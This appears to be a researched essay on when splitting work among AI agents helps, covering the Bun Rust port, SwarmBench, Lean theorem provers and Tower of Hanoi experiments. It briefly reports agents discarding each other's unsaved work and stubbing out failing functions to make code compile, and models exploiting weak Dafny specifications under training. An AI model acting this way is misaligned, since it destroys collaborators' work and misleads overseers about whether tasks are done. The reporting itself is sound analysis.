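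Most of the planning happened before the agents split up. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide from the discussion. Another workflow went through the code's data structures and recorded how long each piece of memory had to last, which is implicit in Zig but must be explicit in Rust. Sumner tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448. For every file, one agent wrote the translation, two reviewed it and one applied their corrections. The reviewers worked in separate contexts with instructions to find faults.

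The guide answers Yan's objection about implicit decisions, at least for this kind of task. Agents translating different files at the same time will choose the same patterns if a shared document prescribes them, and the old code determines almost everything else. Agents still conflicted over things they shared. Two minutes into the full run, agents working in the same copy of the code began using version-control commands that set aside or discarded one another's unsaved work, so Sumner banned the commands. Later, agents that had to get each component to compile replaced the failing functions with empty stubs. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

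When the code was complete, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow sorted by component and divided among the 64 agents. The workflow handled test failures the same way. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and Sumner merged the port after the whole suite passed on all six platforms. The run cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

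At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far more than one person can read. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, but he mainly checked whether the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, and changed their instructions when they weren't. Even with the work divided into small pieces and a record of each, people could not practically check every piece. The compiler, the tests and other copies of the same model did most of the checking.

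Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, disputes that the tests were enough. Andrew Kelley created Zig, and his relationship with Bun had broken down, so he isn't neutral either. He asks why anyone should trust a million lines of unreviewed Rust for passing a test suite that had missed so many bugs in Zig. Part of the answer is that Rust's compiler catches many of the memory errors that the tests had missed, although about 4% of the new code is in blocks that switch off some of its checks. But the port also introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, which makes such mistakes hard to find by comparing the two versions side by side. In one case, a line inside a debugging check ran in every Zig build but stopped running for users after the port, because Rust removes such checks from the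 released version.

The port is nevertheless in wide use. Willison (2026) searched his installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which suggests that Claude Code already runs on the ported version of Bun.

Anthropic (2026) describes a second migration, in which Mike Krieger, who co-leads its Labs group, moved an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He had no ready-made test suite, so he ran seven realistic scenarios through the old and new versions and treated every difference as a bug. He ran the entire migration three times, keeping only the improved rules from the first two runs. Anthropic thinks migrations suit many agents because the agents can work on thousands of files at once, the old program serves as the specification, and each compiler error or failed test becomes the next task.

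Few programming tasks have all these features. Yan made a related point about two earlier projects that many agents had built together, a 200,000-line web browser and a 100,000-line C compiler. He noted that such projects have a simple test of success, while most real software depends on judgement and taste. The Bun port therefore shows that many agents can write code in parallel when someone has made the decisions beforehand and a machine can check the results, but not that they can design a new product this way.

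### Compute, waiting time and room

Subagents can help by using more compute on a problem, finishing sooner, or handling more material than fits in one context. Developers often report these benefits together, but there are other ways to get each one. Developers can also use more compute by giving a single agent a larger compute budget or by making repeated attempts. Compaction frees room in a single agent's context, while finishing sooner requires either parallel work or a faster model.

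*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds. The orchestrator could not use tools or answer by itself, and part of the problem was hidden from it, so it had to delegate to subagents that ran on six smaller models. The smaller models also attempted the problems alone. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested as both an orchestrator and a subagent.

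| Task | Haiku 4.5 alone | Haiku 4.5 as orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding many long documents | 16.10 | 40.36 |
| Writing long surveys | 26.19 | 40.50 |
| Reviewing papers from several perspectives | 65.42 | 78.24 |
| Olympiad-level mathematics | 31.56 | 44.00 |
| Wide web search | 7.01 | 19.05 |
| Treasure hunt game | 0.50 | 6.00 |
| Finding the cause of software failures | 3.19 | 2.00 |
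| Downloading sets of files | 40.11 | 34.30 |
| Average | 23.76 | 33.05 |

The average gain of 9 points includes the effects of extra calls and of Haiku's access to five other models. The largest gain, on long documents, is the best evidence here for the benefit of extra context space, since those problems average more than 200,000 tokens across at least 24 documents. Scores fell on downloading files, though that task looks easy to divide. The best orchestrator, GPT-5.4, averaged 50.49, but Gao and colleagues did not run GPT-5.4 alone, so their results don't show whether a company that already pays for a strong model should delegate to weaker ones. Spending more didn't reliably help, since some of the cheaper systems came close to the best score on five of the eight tasks.

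The cost of extra agents also keeps growing with their number. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications and counted the tokens. Tokens per agent were lowest with roughly eight agents, which the paper calls the optimal population, but total tokens rose throughout. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $n$ agents use

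$$T(n) = 64 + 10n + n^2$$

thousand tokens, where 64 is work that any team has to do once and $n^2$ is the cost of coordination. Tokens per agent, $T(n)/n$, are lowest at eight agents, at 26,000 each. The eight agents together use 208,000 tokens, though, while one agent uses 75,000. A customer pays the total, so one agent is the cheapest choice unless a larger team does better work or finishes sooner. That experiment measured neither.

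In a separate comparison on five applications, Wu and colleagues tested their own design, in which a coordinator directs specialised agents, against Claude Code. Their design completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code, and used about the same number of tokens, but it took 214.5 seconds on average, compared with 159.7. Most of the extra time comes from a single application, for which the paper also reports an implausible 1,174 tokens for over a thousand lines of code. The token counts and times are therefore not very reliable, though the results show no time saved by adding agents.

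How much time subagents save depends on how the work divides. If four subtasks take 2, 3, 3 and 10 minutes, one agent needs 18 minutes and four subagents working in parallel need 10, plus the time to write the briefs and combine the results. A fifth subagent saves nothing unless the orchestrator can split the longest subtask. In SwarmBench, Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with fewer. Anthropic says that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. Part of that saving came from letting each subagent make three or more tool calls at once, which a single agent could also do.

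The Bun port is the clearest example of subagents saving time. If all 64 agents had worked throughout the 11 days, they would have done 704 agent-days of work, which could have taken a single agent at the same speed nearly two years. Much of that work was review, and code written by a more capable model might need less of it. A better model could also do the same work in fewer steps, but a single agent would still have to do them one at a time.

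## Why do theorem provers still split proofs into subgoals?

The compiler and tests that checked the Bun port missed some mistakes. Formal theorem proving has a much stricter check. Lean, the formal language in which AlphaProof wrote its proofs, comes with a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic, and otherwise reports where the proof failed. Explicit decomposition has also held up well in this field. Some of the strongest systems still break a theorem into subgoals and prove each one in separate model calls.

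Lean lets you write a proof with gaps in it. The keyword `have` states an intermediate claim, and `sorry` stands in for a proof that nobody has written yet. This sketch shows that n² + n is always even:

```lean
theorem even_example (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * n + n := by
  have h1 : n * n + n = n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  rw [h1]
  exact h2
```

The last two lines derive the theorem from the two claims, h1 and h2, and Lean checks this derivation immediately. So before anyone has proved h1 or h2, you know that together they would prove the theorem. Each gap is now a smaller theorem that a separate call can work on. However, Lean does not check whether the claims are true, so a sketch with a false subgoal also passes.

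### Training on assembled proofs

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, used sketches like this to train a model that writes whole proofs in one call. The sketches came from DeepSeek-V3, a large general model that reasons well about mathematics in words but struggles to write complete Lean proofs. They prompted it to think through a theorem in ordinary language, break the proof into steps, and write each step as a `have` ending in `sorry`. A program turned each subgoal into a separate theorem, with the earlier subgoals as premises, and a much smaller prover with 7 billion parameters searched for the proofs. Once the small prover had proved every subgoal, the program could combine the results into a complete proof of the original theorem.

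Ren and colleagues kept the problems that the small prover could prove only piece by piece. This gave them just hundreds of examples, each consisting of DeepSeek-V3's chain of thought followed by the assembled proof. They fine-tuned a 671-billion-parameter model on these examples and on a larger set of proofs without reasoning. Then they applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepts and 0 for any other. Early in this training, the model's proofs often departed from the plan in its own chain of thought, so they added a temporary reward for including every planned subgoal. They found that this made proofs more accurate, especially for complex theorems.

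The recipe resembles iterated amplification, because a system that delegates subgoals produces the training data for a model that answers directly. But the reinforcement learning stage rewards any proof Lean accepts, whether or not it matches the delegating system's answer, so the trained model can surpass that system. The paper allows only one comparison between the two, and the gain was small. On the 244 validation problems of miniF2F, a collection of high-school competition problems written in Lean, the general model and the small prover together solved 220 during training. The finished model then made up to 8,192 attempts at each of the remaining 24 and solved two. The validation problems were part of the training material, so this result is weak evidence about performance on new theorems.

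The finished model proved 61.9% of the 244 test problems with one attempt each, 82.4% with 32 attempts and 88.9% with 8,192. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 49 of 658 problems in PutnamBench, a harder set from a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates.

### Hilbert's recursion

DeepSeek's pipeline split each theorem to make training data. *HILBERT* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) splits theorems while proving them, and splits the subgoals again when necessary. The system, from Apple and UC San Diego, needs no training of its own. It combines a general reasoning model, called the reasoner, with a specialised prover, a search engine for Mathlib (Lean's main library of proved theorems) and Lean itself.

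1. The prover makes four attempts at the whole theorem. If Lean accepts one, the work is done.
2. Otherwise the reasoner looks up useful theorems in Mathlib, writes a detailed proof in ordinary language, and turns it into a Lean sketch with `sorry` in the gaps.
3. The reasoner restates each gap as an independent theorem with the premises it needs.
4. The reasoner fills each gap in the sketch with a call to the matching theorem. Lean checks that this assembled proof would be complete if all those theorems had proofs.
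5. The prover makes four attempts at each subgoal. If they fail, the reasoner judges whether the subgoal is true and provable. If not, it goes back and repairs the sketch. If so, it tries to write a short proof itself, correcting it from Lean's error messages.
6. A subgoal that is still unproved goes back to step 2 as a theorem in its own right, down to a depth of five levels. When every subgoal has a proof, the program joins them to the assembled sketch.

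The best configuration used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoner and Goedel-Prover-V2, an open 32-billion-parameter model that normally writes whole proofs, as the prover. This configuration failed on only two of the miniF2F test problems. The table compares it with other systems, using figures from Varambally and colleagues and Ren and colleagues. Delta Prover, like Hilbert, splits theorems and repairs proofs from Lean's feedback, but uses only a general model. Seed-Prover, a proprietary model, writes whole proofs but adds the lemmas it proves (smaller theorems used to prove a larger one) to a pool shared across attempts.

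| System | Method | Budget per problem | miniF2F test | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | Whole proofs | 8,192 attempts; 1,024 on PutnamBench | 88.9% | 49 of 658 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | Whole proofs with self-correction | 1,024 attempts; 184 on PutnamBench | 92.6% | 86 of 644 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whole proofs | 16,384 attempts | 49.1% | not given |
| Delta Prover with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Splitting and repair | 16,384 calls | 95.9% | not given |
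| Seed-Prover | Whole proofs with a lemma pool | not given | 99.6% | 331 of 657 |
| Hilbert with gpt-oss-120b | Recursive splitting | Same limits as below | 90.8% | 88 of 660 |
| Hilbert with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Recursive splitting | Up to 11,300 calls on miniF2F | 99.2% | 462 of 660 |

The best PutnamBench score had risen further by 2026. In an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 scored nearly 88%, but gives no figure for its compute.

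Hilbert uses many tokens, but sampling whole proofs can use even more. With DeepSeek's 7B prover, Hilbert proved 98.4% of the miniF2F test set, using about 2.2 million tokens on average for problems that needed splitting and 27 million for the hardest. The same 7B model, writing whole proofs with a chain of thought, proved 82.0%. It averages about 4,500 tokens per attempt, so 8,192 attempts at a theorem it never proves use about 37 million. The difference in price is smaller than the token counts suggest, though, because most of Hilbert's tokens come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a token from a commercial model costs more than one from a small open model.

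### Five subgoals at 0.3 each

Simple arithmetic explains why splitting can save so much. Suppose a proof needs five independent steps, and a model gets each one right with probability 0.3. A whole-proof attempt succeeds only if all five are right at once, which has probability

$$0.3^5 = 0.00243.$$

Suppose a proof has five steps and a model has an independent 0.3 chance of proving each one. An event with probability $p$ on each independent try takes $1/p$ tries on average, so the model needs $1/0.3^5 \approx 412$ attempts at the whole proof. If it works on the steps separately and keeps each success, it needs $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ attempts per step, or about 17 in all, and each attempt is shorter than a whole proof.

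The gap is even larger if you want a 95% chance of success. That takes 1,232 attempts at the whole proof, while 13 attempts at each subgoal, 65 in total, are enough.

Baba, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prover Agent*, prove a general version of this result. If a theorem contains $m$ equally difficult subgoals, each with probability $p$ of being proved in one attempt, the number of direct attempts grows like $p^{-m}$. With lemmas, it grows like $p^{-s}$, where $s$ is the number of subgoals in the largest remaining piece. Splitting the five-step proof into pieces of two and three steps would take about $0.3^{-2} + 0.3^{-3} \approx 48$ attempts. This is worse than the 17 needed when every step is separate but far better than the 412 needed for a direct proof, so a designer who prefers larger pieces keeps much of the reduction in attempts.

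The theorem also implies that the best lemmas are about equally difficult. If four steps of a proof each succeed with probability 0.8 and the fifth with probability 0.01, proving everything in one attempt takes about 244 tries on average, while proving the steps separately takes about 105 in total. About 100 of those 105 tries go to the fifth step, which splitting off the others doesn't make easier.

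### When the arithmetic fails

The calculation assumes independent steps, a correct split, and a checker that makes no mistakes. Real provers violate each assumption to some extent.

Independence matters because one piece of knowledge may decide several steps. In the extreme case, the model gets all five steps right if it has the right idea and all five wrong if it doesn't. A whole proof then succeeds with probability 0.3, so three or four attempts are enough on average, and working on the steps separately wastes effort. Repeated attempts at the same theorem aren't independent either. In Baba and colleagues' tests, whole-proof sampling without feedback stopped improving after about 80 attempts, which suggests that the model had almost no chance of proving the remaining theorems. Splitting those proofs helps only if the model can do the resulting steps.

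A wrong split can waste all the work done on its subgoals. Suppose that only one plan in ten works, and that the system spends up to 65 attempts on a plan before giving up. On average, it will try nine bad plans before a good one, using up to 585 attempts on them. Proving the theorem whole also requires a good plan, so that takes about 4,115 attempts under the same assumption. Splitting still takes fewer attempts, but by a factor of about 7 instead of 25.

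Bad splits are common in practice. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for proofs that a program meets its specification on every possible input. The model proposed lemmas together with a proof that the lemmas imply the goal. Lean rejected that proof in 45% to 59% of proposals, depending on the benchmark. In 32% to 46% of runs, random testing found a counterexample to at least one lemma. The tests take little compute, so the system can discard a split with a false lemma before it tries to prove any of the lemmas. Hilbert instead relies on the reasoner's judgement, which is slower and can be wrong.

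Lean's logic is exact, but the software around it can have bugs. Baba and colleagues describe two that could lead a benchmark to accept invalid proofs, and took precautions against both. A revised version of DeepSeek's paper, which fixed one of them, gives 47 PutnamBench solutions instead of 49. A more serious problem is that a checker verifies the theorem as written, which may not be the theorem the writer meant. Tan trained open models on programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and the share that passed rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Much of the apparent progress came from models exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. On a cleaned-up set of tasks, training with several rounds of feedback raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

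### Removing the decomposition

The direct way to test whether splitting a proof into subgoals helps is to remove it and keep everything else the same. No experiment here does exactly that, though some come close.

Varambally and colleagues tested Hilbert on miniF2F at different recursion depths. It scored 75% with no splitting, 98.4% at depth two and 98.7% at depth three. But the version without splitting was only the prover with four attempts, while the others also had a strong reasoner, library search and hundreds of extra calls. Most of the difference might therefore come from the added compute and model.

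Li and colleagues report a better test on Verina, a set of 189 program-verification tasks. The off-the-shelf model gpt-oss-120b solved 20.1% of the tasks by writing whole proofs and 44.9% by splitting them with their procedure. Both runs used the same model, so a stronger model can't explain the gain, but the runs had different budgets. In another comparison, Gemini 3 Flash solved 19.6% with whole proofs and 54.4% when GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the splits and Gemini only filled the gaps. Part of that gain may be due to GPT-5.2 Pro's mathematical ability rather than to the splitting.

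Their own trained model has 8 billion parameters and both splits and proves. They score each split with a measure that is easy to compute. The score is zero if the lemmas don't imply the goal or if testing finds a counterexample to one of them. Otherwise it measures how much simpler the most complex lemma is than the goal, based on the number of operators such as "and", "for all" and calls to program functions. In their example, a goal with 18 operators splits into lemmas with 7 and 8, so the larger lemma has less than half as many operators as the goal. Training rewards the model for high scores, and the same score ranks candidate splits when the model runs.

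The finished system solved 68.8% of Verina and 62.0% of 427 tasks across three benchmarks, while the best of the provers trained on mathematics solved 23.8% with 128 attempts per task. Li and colleagues state that these comparisons do not use equal compute. Much of the result also comes from repeated runs, since one run solved 29.1% of Verina and 32 runs solved 68.8%.

Prover Agent gives the weakest support for splitting, although its paper contains the theorem that favours it. The system first has small models attempt each problem directly, then uses Lean's feedback to repair the attempt with the fewest errors, and turns to lemmas only if both steps fail. On miniF2F, the stages before lemmas solved 82.0% of problems with one prover, 85.7% with another and 86.9% with the two combined, all within 100 attempts. Adding lemmas and 160 more attempts raised these figures to 82.8%, 86.5% and 88.1%,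 a gain of two or three problems out of 244. On PutnamBench, lemmas raised the number of problems solved from 20 to 25, while the same prover alone solved 22 with a slightly larger budget.

The theorem doesn't fully apply to these runs, because many of the lemmas are not pieces of the final proof. They may be special cases, such as trying $n^2 + n$ and $n^2 + 3n$ before proving that $n^2 + an$ is even for every odd $a$. Baba and colleagues argue that such lemmas help the model choose a strategy. Suppose the model has eight equally likely strategies and only one works. If the lemmas rule out four of the wrong ones, its chance of picking the right one doubles. This benefit comes from exploring before committing to a proof, which a single long chain of thought could also do.

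### Provers that do without the split

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 show how far a model can get by writing whole proofs. Seed-Prover scored slightly higher on miniF2F than Hilbert, but it is a less clear example because it shares a pool of proved lemmas between attempts, which preserves partial successes as splitting into subgoals does.

Hilbert's results with a weaker reasoner are stronger evidence against splitting. With gpt-oss-120b in place of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Goedel-Prover-V2 still writing the proofs, Hilbert solved 13.3% of PutnamBench. Goedel-Prover-V2 alone solved 13.4% with 184 attempts per problem. On miniF2F, the weaker version of Hilbert scored 90.8%, below the 92.2% that the prover reached alone with 8,192 attempts. Both versions of Hilbert used the same recursive procedure, so its success depends on whether the reasoner can find a good split. General models acquire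 that kind of mathematical ability through end-to-end training. According to Varambally and colleagues, general reasoning models could already solve about 83% of PutnamBench problems in ordinary language when the best open provers solved 13% in Lean. Hilbert mainly turns the reasoner's existing ability into formal proofs.

If that is so, a general model that runs Lean, reads the errors and revises its own proof might not need a separate splitter. AlphaProof had already shown how much a model can learn from such a checker. The available comparisons only partly test this alternative. Li and colleagues compared their system with general models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, and the best of these solved 23.6% of one benchmark and under 20% of the other two. But the general models had to write a complete proof in a single pass, without running Lean and trying again.

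Tan compared two systems that used the same base model and received Lean's feedback. Direct repair from Lean's error messages solved 46.2% of a pilot set, and the full system, with splitting, diagnostics and a separate step for revising proofs, solved 69.2%. These percentages fit 6 and 9 tasks out of 13, or multiples of them, so the difference could be as small as three tasks. On Verina, splitting plus revision solved 7 of 42 tasks that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Results were weak on a new benchmark drawn from a real cryptography library. This is modest evidence that splitting helps an agent that already has Lean, and it does not cover the most capable models of 2026.

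### What the checker adds and what the split adds

The checker alone accounts for much of the advantage on miniF2F. Because Lean can verify a proof, a system can keep sampling until one passes, without guessing which attempt is right. At the programming olympiad, o1-ioi had to guess and missed a gold medal as a result. Goedel-Prover-V2 rose from 74.6% with four attempts to 92.2% with 8,192, without any splitting. Resampling therefore recovers 17.6 of the 24.6 points between the four-attempt score and Hilbert's 99.2%. The remaining seven come from a combination of splitting, Gemini's mathematical ability, library search and error correction.

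Splitting matters more on harder problems. When sampling whole proofs, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 22 PutnamBench problems with 32 attempts per problem and 49 with 1,024, so it seems unlikely to reach Hilbert's 462 through more attempts alone. On miniF2F, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.1% when it sampled whole proofs and 95.9% inside Delta Prover, on the same nominal budget. Delta Prover also used Lean's feedback, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from splitting. Splitting also allows proofs that are too long for one context. Hilbert used up to 27 million tokens on a single theorem, and the longest proof in Li and colleagues' experiments was 680 lines.

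The number of attempts that splitting a proof saves also depends on the checker. In the five-step example, 17 attempts are enough only because Lean confirms each correct step, so the system can keep it and move on. Without a check, the system would have to accept its first answer to each subgoal, and all five would be right with probability 0.00243, the same as for a single attempt at the whole proof. Decomposition turns a product of probabilities into a sum only where a checker can reliably distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones, and outside formal proof an overseer usually has to rely on a weaker check than Lean.

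## When do long sequential tasks need to be split into steps?

Most long tasks have no checker like Lean, and in many of them each step depends on the one before, so an early mistake ruins everything after it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without error, and about a 1-in-23,000 chance of completing 1,000. In 2025, researchers used the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to argue about whether a single chain of thought can complete such a task, and whether splitting the task would help.

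### Where the reasoning models failed

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. You have to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others at increasing sizes. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. The paper mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart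 without reasoning training. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move meant failure.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models led at middle sizes, and beyond a certain size every model scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models started to fail at seven or eight disks. R1 solved 18% of its eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine. Most models failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24.

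The models also wrote fewer thinking tokens once a puzzle was far too hard for them, although their token limit allowed many more. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, the models still failed at about the same sizes.

Some of this collapse could come from compounding errors. Because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, a model that gets 1% of its moves wrong at every puzzle size would solve about 28% of seven-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and 0.6% of nine-disk puzzles. But compounding doesn't explain why Claude typically went wrong at about the fourth move of River Crossing, or why it failed before move 50 with twelve disks when it got past move 100 with ten.

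### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. Each written move takes about 10 tokens, so a 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. Apple had tested puzzles with 13 or more disks. It had also scored models on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution.

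These objections apply only to the largest puzzles. An eight-disk solution takes about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before any token limit. He thought the models were cutting long lists short anyway. Someone who repeated the experiment had seen a model write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves and would take about 330,000 tokens to write out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

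So the models could produce the recursive solution. Shojaee and colleagues replied that this is little evidence that they can carry it out, since standard programs for the puzzle are probably in their training data. They compared the argument to that of a student who complains about integrating by hand in an exam because software can do it.

The revised paper drops the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. It also shows that the token limit doesn't explain the failures with ten disks, where the first wrong move usually came around move 100, long before the model could have run out of tokens. To test whether random token choices were to blame, the paper reports runs of R1 with greedy decoding. R1 still collapsed, and on the Tower of Hanoi it did so one disk earlier than with random sampling. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main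 cause, but not compounding errors, because a greedy model that misreads one position in a hundred will still almost never complete the 1,023 moves that ten disks require.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position the last one had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks upward. The threshold is approximate, since they ran ten trials at each size with one model. Still, the result is hard to explain if output length was the main problem.

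They also had two copies of the model take turns, each proposing the next few moves after seeing the other's. This did worse and began to struggle at four disks. The copies rarely made illegal moves, but they often went back and forth between the same positions without getting closer to the goal.

On River Crossing, by contrast, when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, in up to 200 moves. The hardest case was five pairs with a three-person boat, which takes far fewer moves but can be solved by very few sequences of crossings. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so a long solution repeats the same two crossings. Length alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model needs help with a task.

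### One move per call

In the Gemini experiment, splitting the task shortened each answer but didn't correct any mistakes. Each call started from the position the previous call had reached, including any wrong moves, so the errors compounded as before. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) combined splitting with error correction. Their system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

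Each call in MAKER makes one move. Its prompt contains the current position, the previous move and a short rule. The rule is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The call returns its move and the resulting position, and ordinary code extracts both and puts them in the next prompt.

The program makes several model calls for each step and counts each answer as a vote. It accepts the first answer to lead every other by $k$ votes. It discards any response that is too long or has the wrong format and samples another.

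### Why a lead of k votes is enough

Let $p$ be the chance that a single vote is correct, and suppose the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same answer. If a sequence of votes ends with the correct answer $k$ ahead and contains $a$ wrong votes, it contains $a + k$ correct ones, so its probability is $p^{a+k}(1-p)^a$. Swapping the correct and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and the probability of that sequence is $(1-p)^{a+k}p^a$.

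The original sequence is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever $a$ is. Every sequence that the correct answer wins has one mirror image that the wrong answer wins, so the correct answer is also $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as likely to win overall. The two chances add up to 1, which gives

$$P(\text{step correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

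For a task of $s$ steps, the chance that every step is correct is this number to the power $s$.

Suppose $p = 0.99$, so that a single vote is 99 times as likely to be right as wrong. With $k = 3$, each step is $99^3$, or about 970,000, times as likely to go right as wrong. Over 1,048,575 steps, the expected number of mistakes is about 1.08, and the chance of making none is about 34%. With $k = 4$, each step is about 96 million times as likely to go right as wrong, the expected number of mistakes falls to 0.011, and the chance of making none rises to about 99%. Going from $k = 3$ to $k = 4$ raises the average number of votes per step from 3.06 to 4.08, or about a third more calls.

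The table shows the chance of a perfect run over 1,048,575 steps for three error rates.

| Required lead | 1 wrong vote in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0 | about 0 | 35% |
| 3 | about 0 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | about 0 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 14% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At $p = 0.99$, requiring a lead of one more vote allows a task 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the total cost grows slightly faster than the number of steps.

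If each call makes $m$ moves instead of one, a vote counts only if the whole run of moves matches, and the formula for cost grows roughly in proportion to $1/p^{m-1}$. With $p = 0.99$, ten moves per call cost only about 9% more than one, 100 moves cost 2.7 times as much, and 1,000 moves cost about 23,000 times as much. So the steps have to be small, but they can be longer than one move. Ten moves per call might even be cheaper in practice, because the calculation leaves out the cost of repeating the prompt for every call. But it also assumes that a model is as accurate on its tenth move as on its first.

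### The model and the cost

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rates of several models on a sample of single steps. The rates hardly changed as they added disks. Small models without reasoning training were about as accurate as more advanced reasoning models. The small open model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost for a 95% chance of success. Of the proprietary models, o3-mini made the fewest errors, but OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini was cheapest by thousands of dollars. They used gpt-4.1-mini for the run because its service was more reliable. Its error rate was closer to 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100, so a lead of three was enough.

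That lead means at least 3.1 million calls. The shortest responses in the first round of voting were 256 tokens long, so the run produced at least about 800 million output tokens. Nearly all of these came from the first three votes for each step, because very few steps needed more. The votes for a step can run in parallel, which saves some time, but the steps have to run in order.

MAKER's rule for discarding answers is based on how the model failed. About one in ten responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong. In one, the model misread which disk was on top of a stack and found three legal moves when the rule should have allowed only one. It then repeated the same reasoning until it reached its limit of 2,048 tokens. Badly formatted answers often came with similar confusion, so MAKER discards them too, instead of trying to repair them as an earlier version did.

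Discarding these answers matters because the derivation assumes that errors are independent. If they were, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole run. This happened on many more steps when long answers were allowed and badly formatted ones were repaired. The strict rules removed some of these cases but not all.

Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The prompt listed one stack with its bottom disk first, and some calls mistook that disk, number 14, for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. These calls wrote the resulting stack in two different ways, which split their votes between two wrong answers. If they had all written it the same way, one wrong answer would have received all their votes.

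Voting lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If each vote has a 40% chance of going to the right answer and a 60% chance of going to a single wrong one, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right one 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten reduces that to less than 2%.

### What the million steps leave out

The engineers gave MAKER its strategy and steps. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, or working out how to solve a problem, from execution, and they tested only execution. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) likewise describes the result as the flawless execution of "a known plan".

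The choice of rule probably mattered as much as the vote. Apple had also given its models a solution, but it was the recursive one, which requires remembering which smaller stack you are moving. MAKER's rule needs only the last move and the current position, which is 20 numbers in three lists, so everything a call needs fits in a short prompt.

A program of a few lines also solves the puzzle without mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues call their result a "multi-agent advantage" because a single agent can't solve the problem, but that is true only if the agent has to write every move itself. Lawsen's test suggests that a single model could write the program, and if it could also run code, it could finish for a tiny fraction of the cost. Meyerson and colleagues accept that code can solve the puzzle, and say they chose it to test whether models can stay accurate over many steps.

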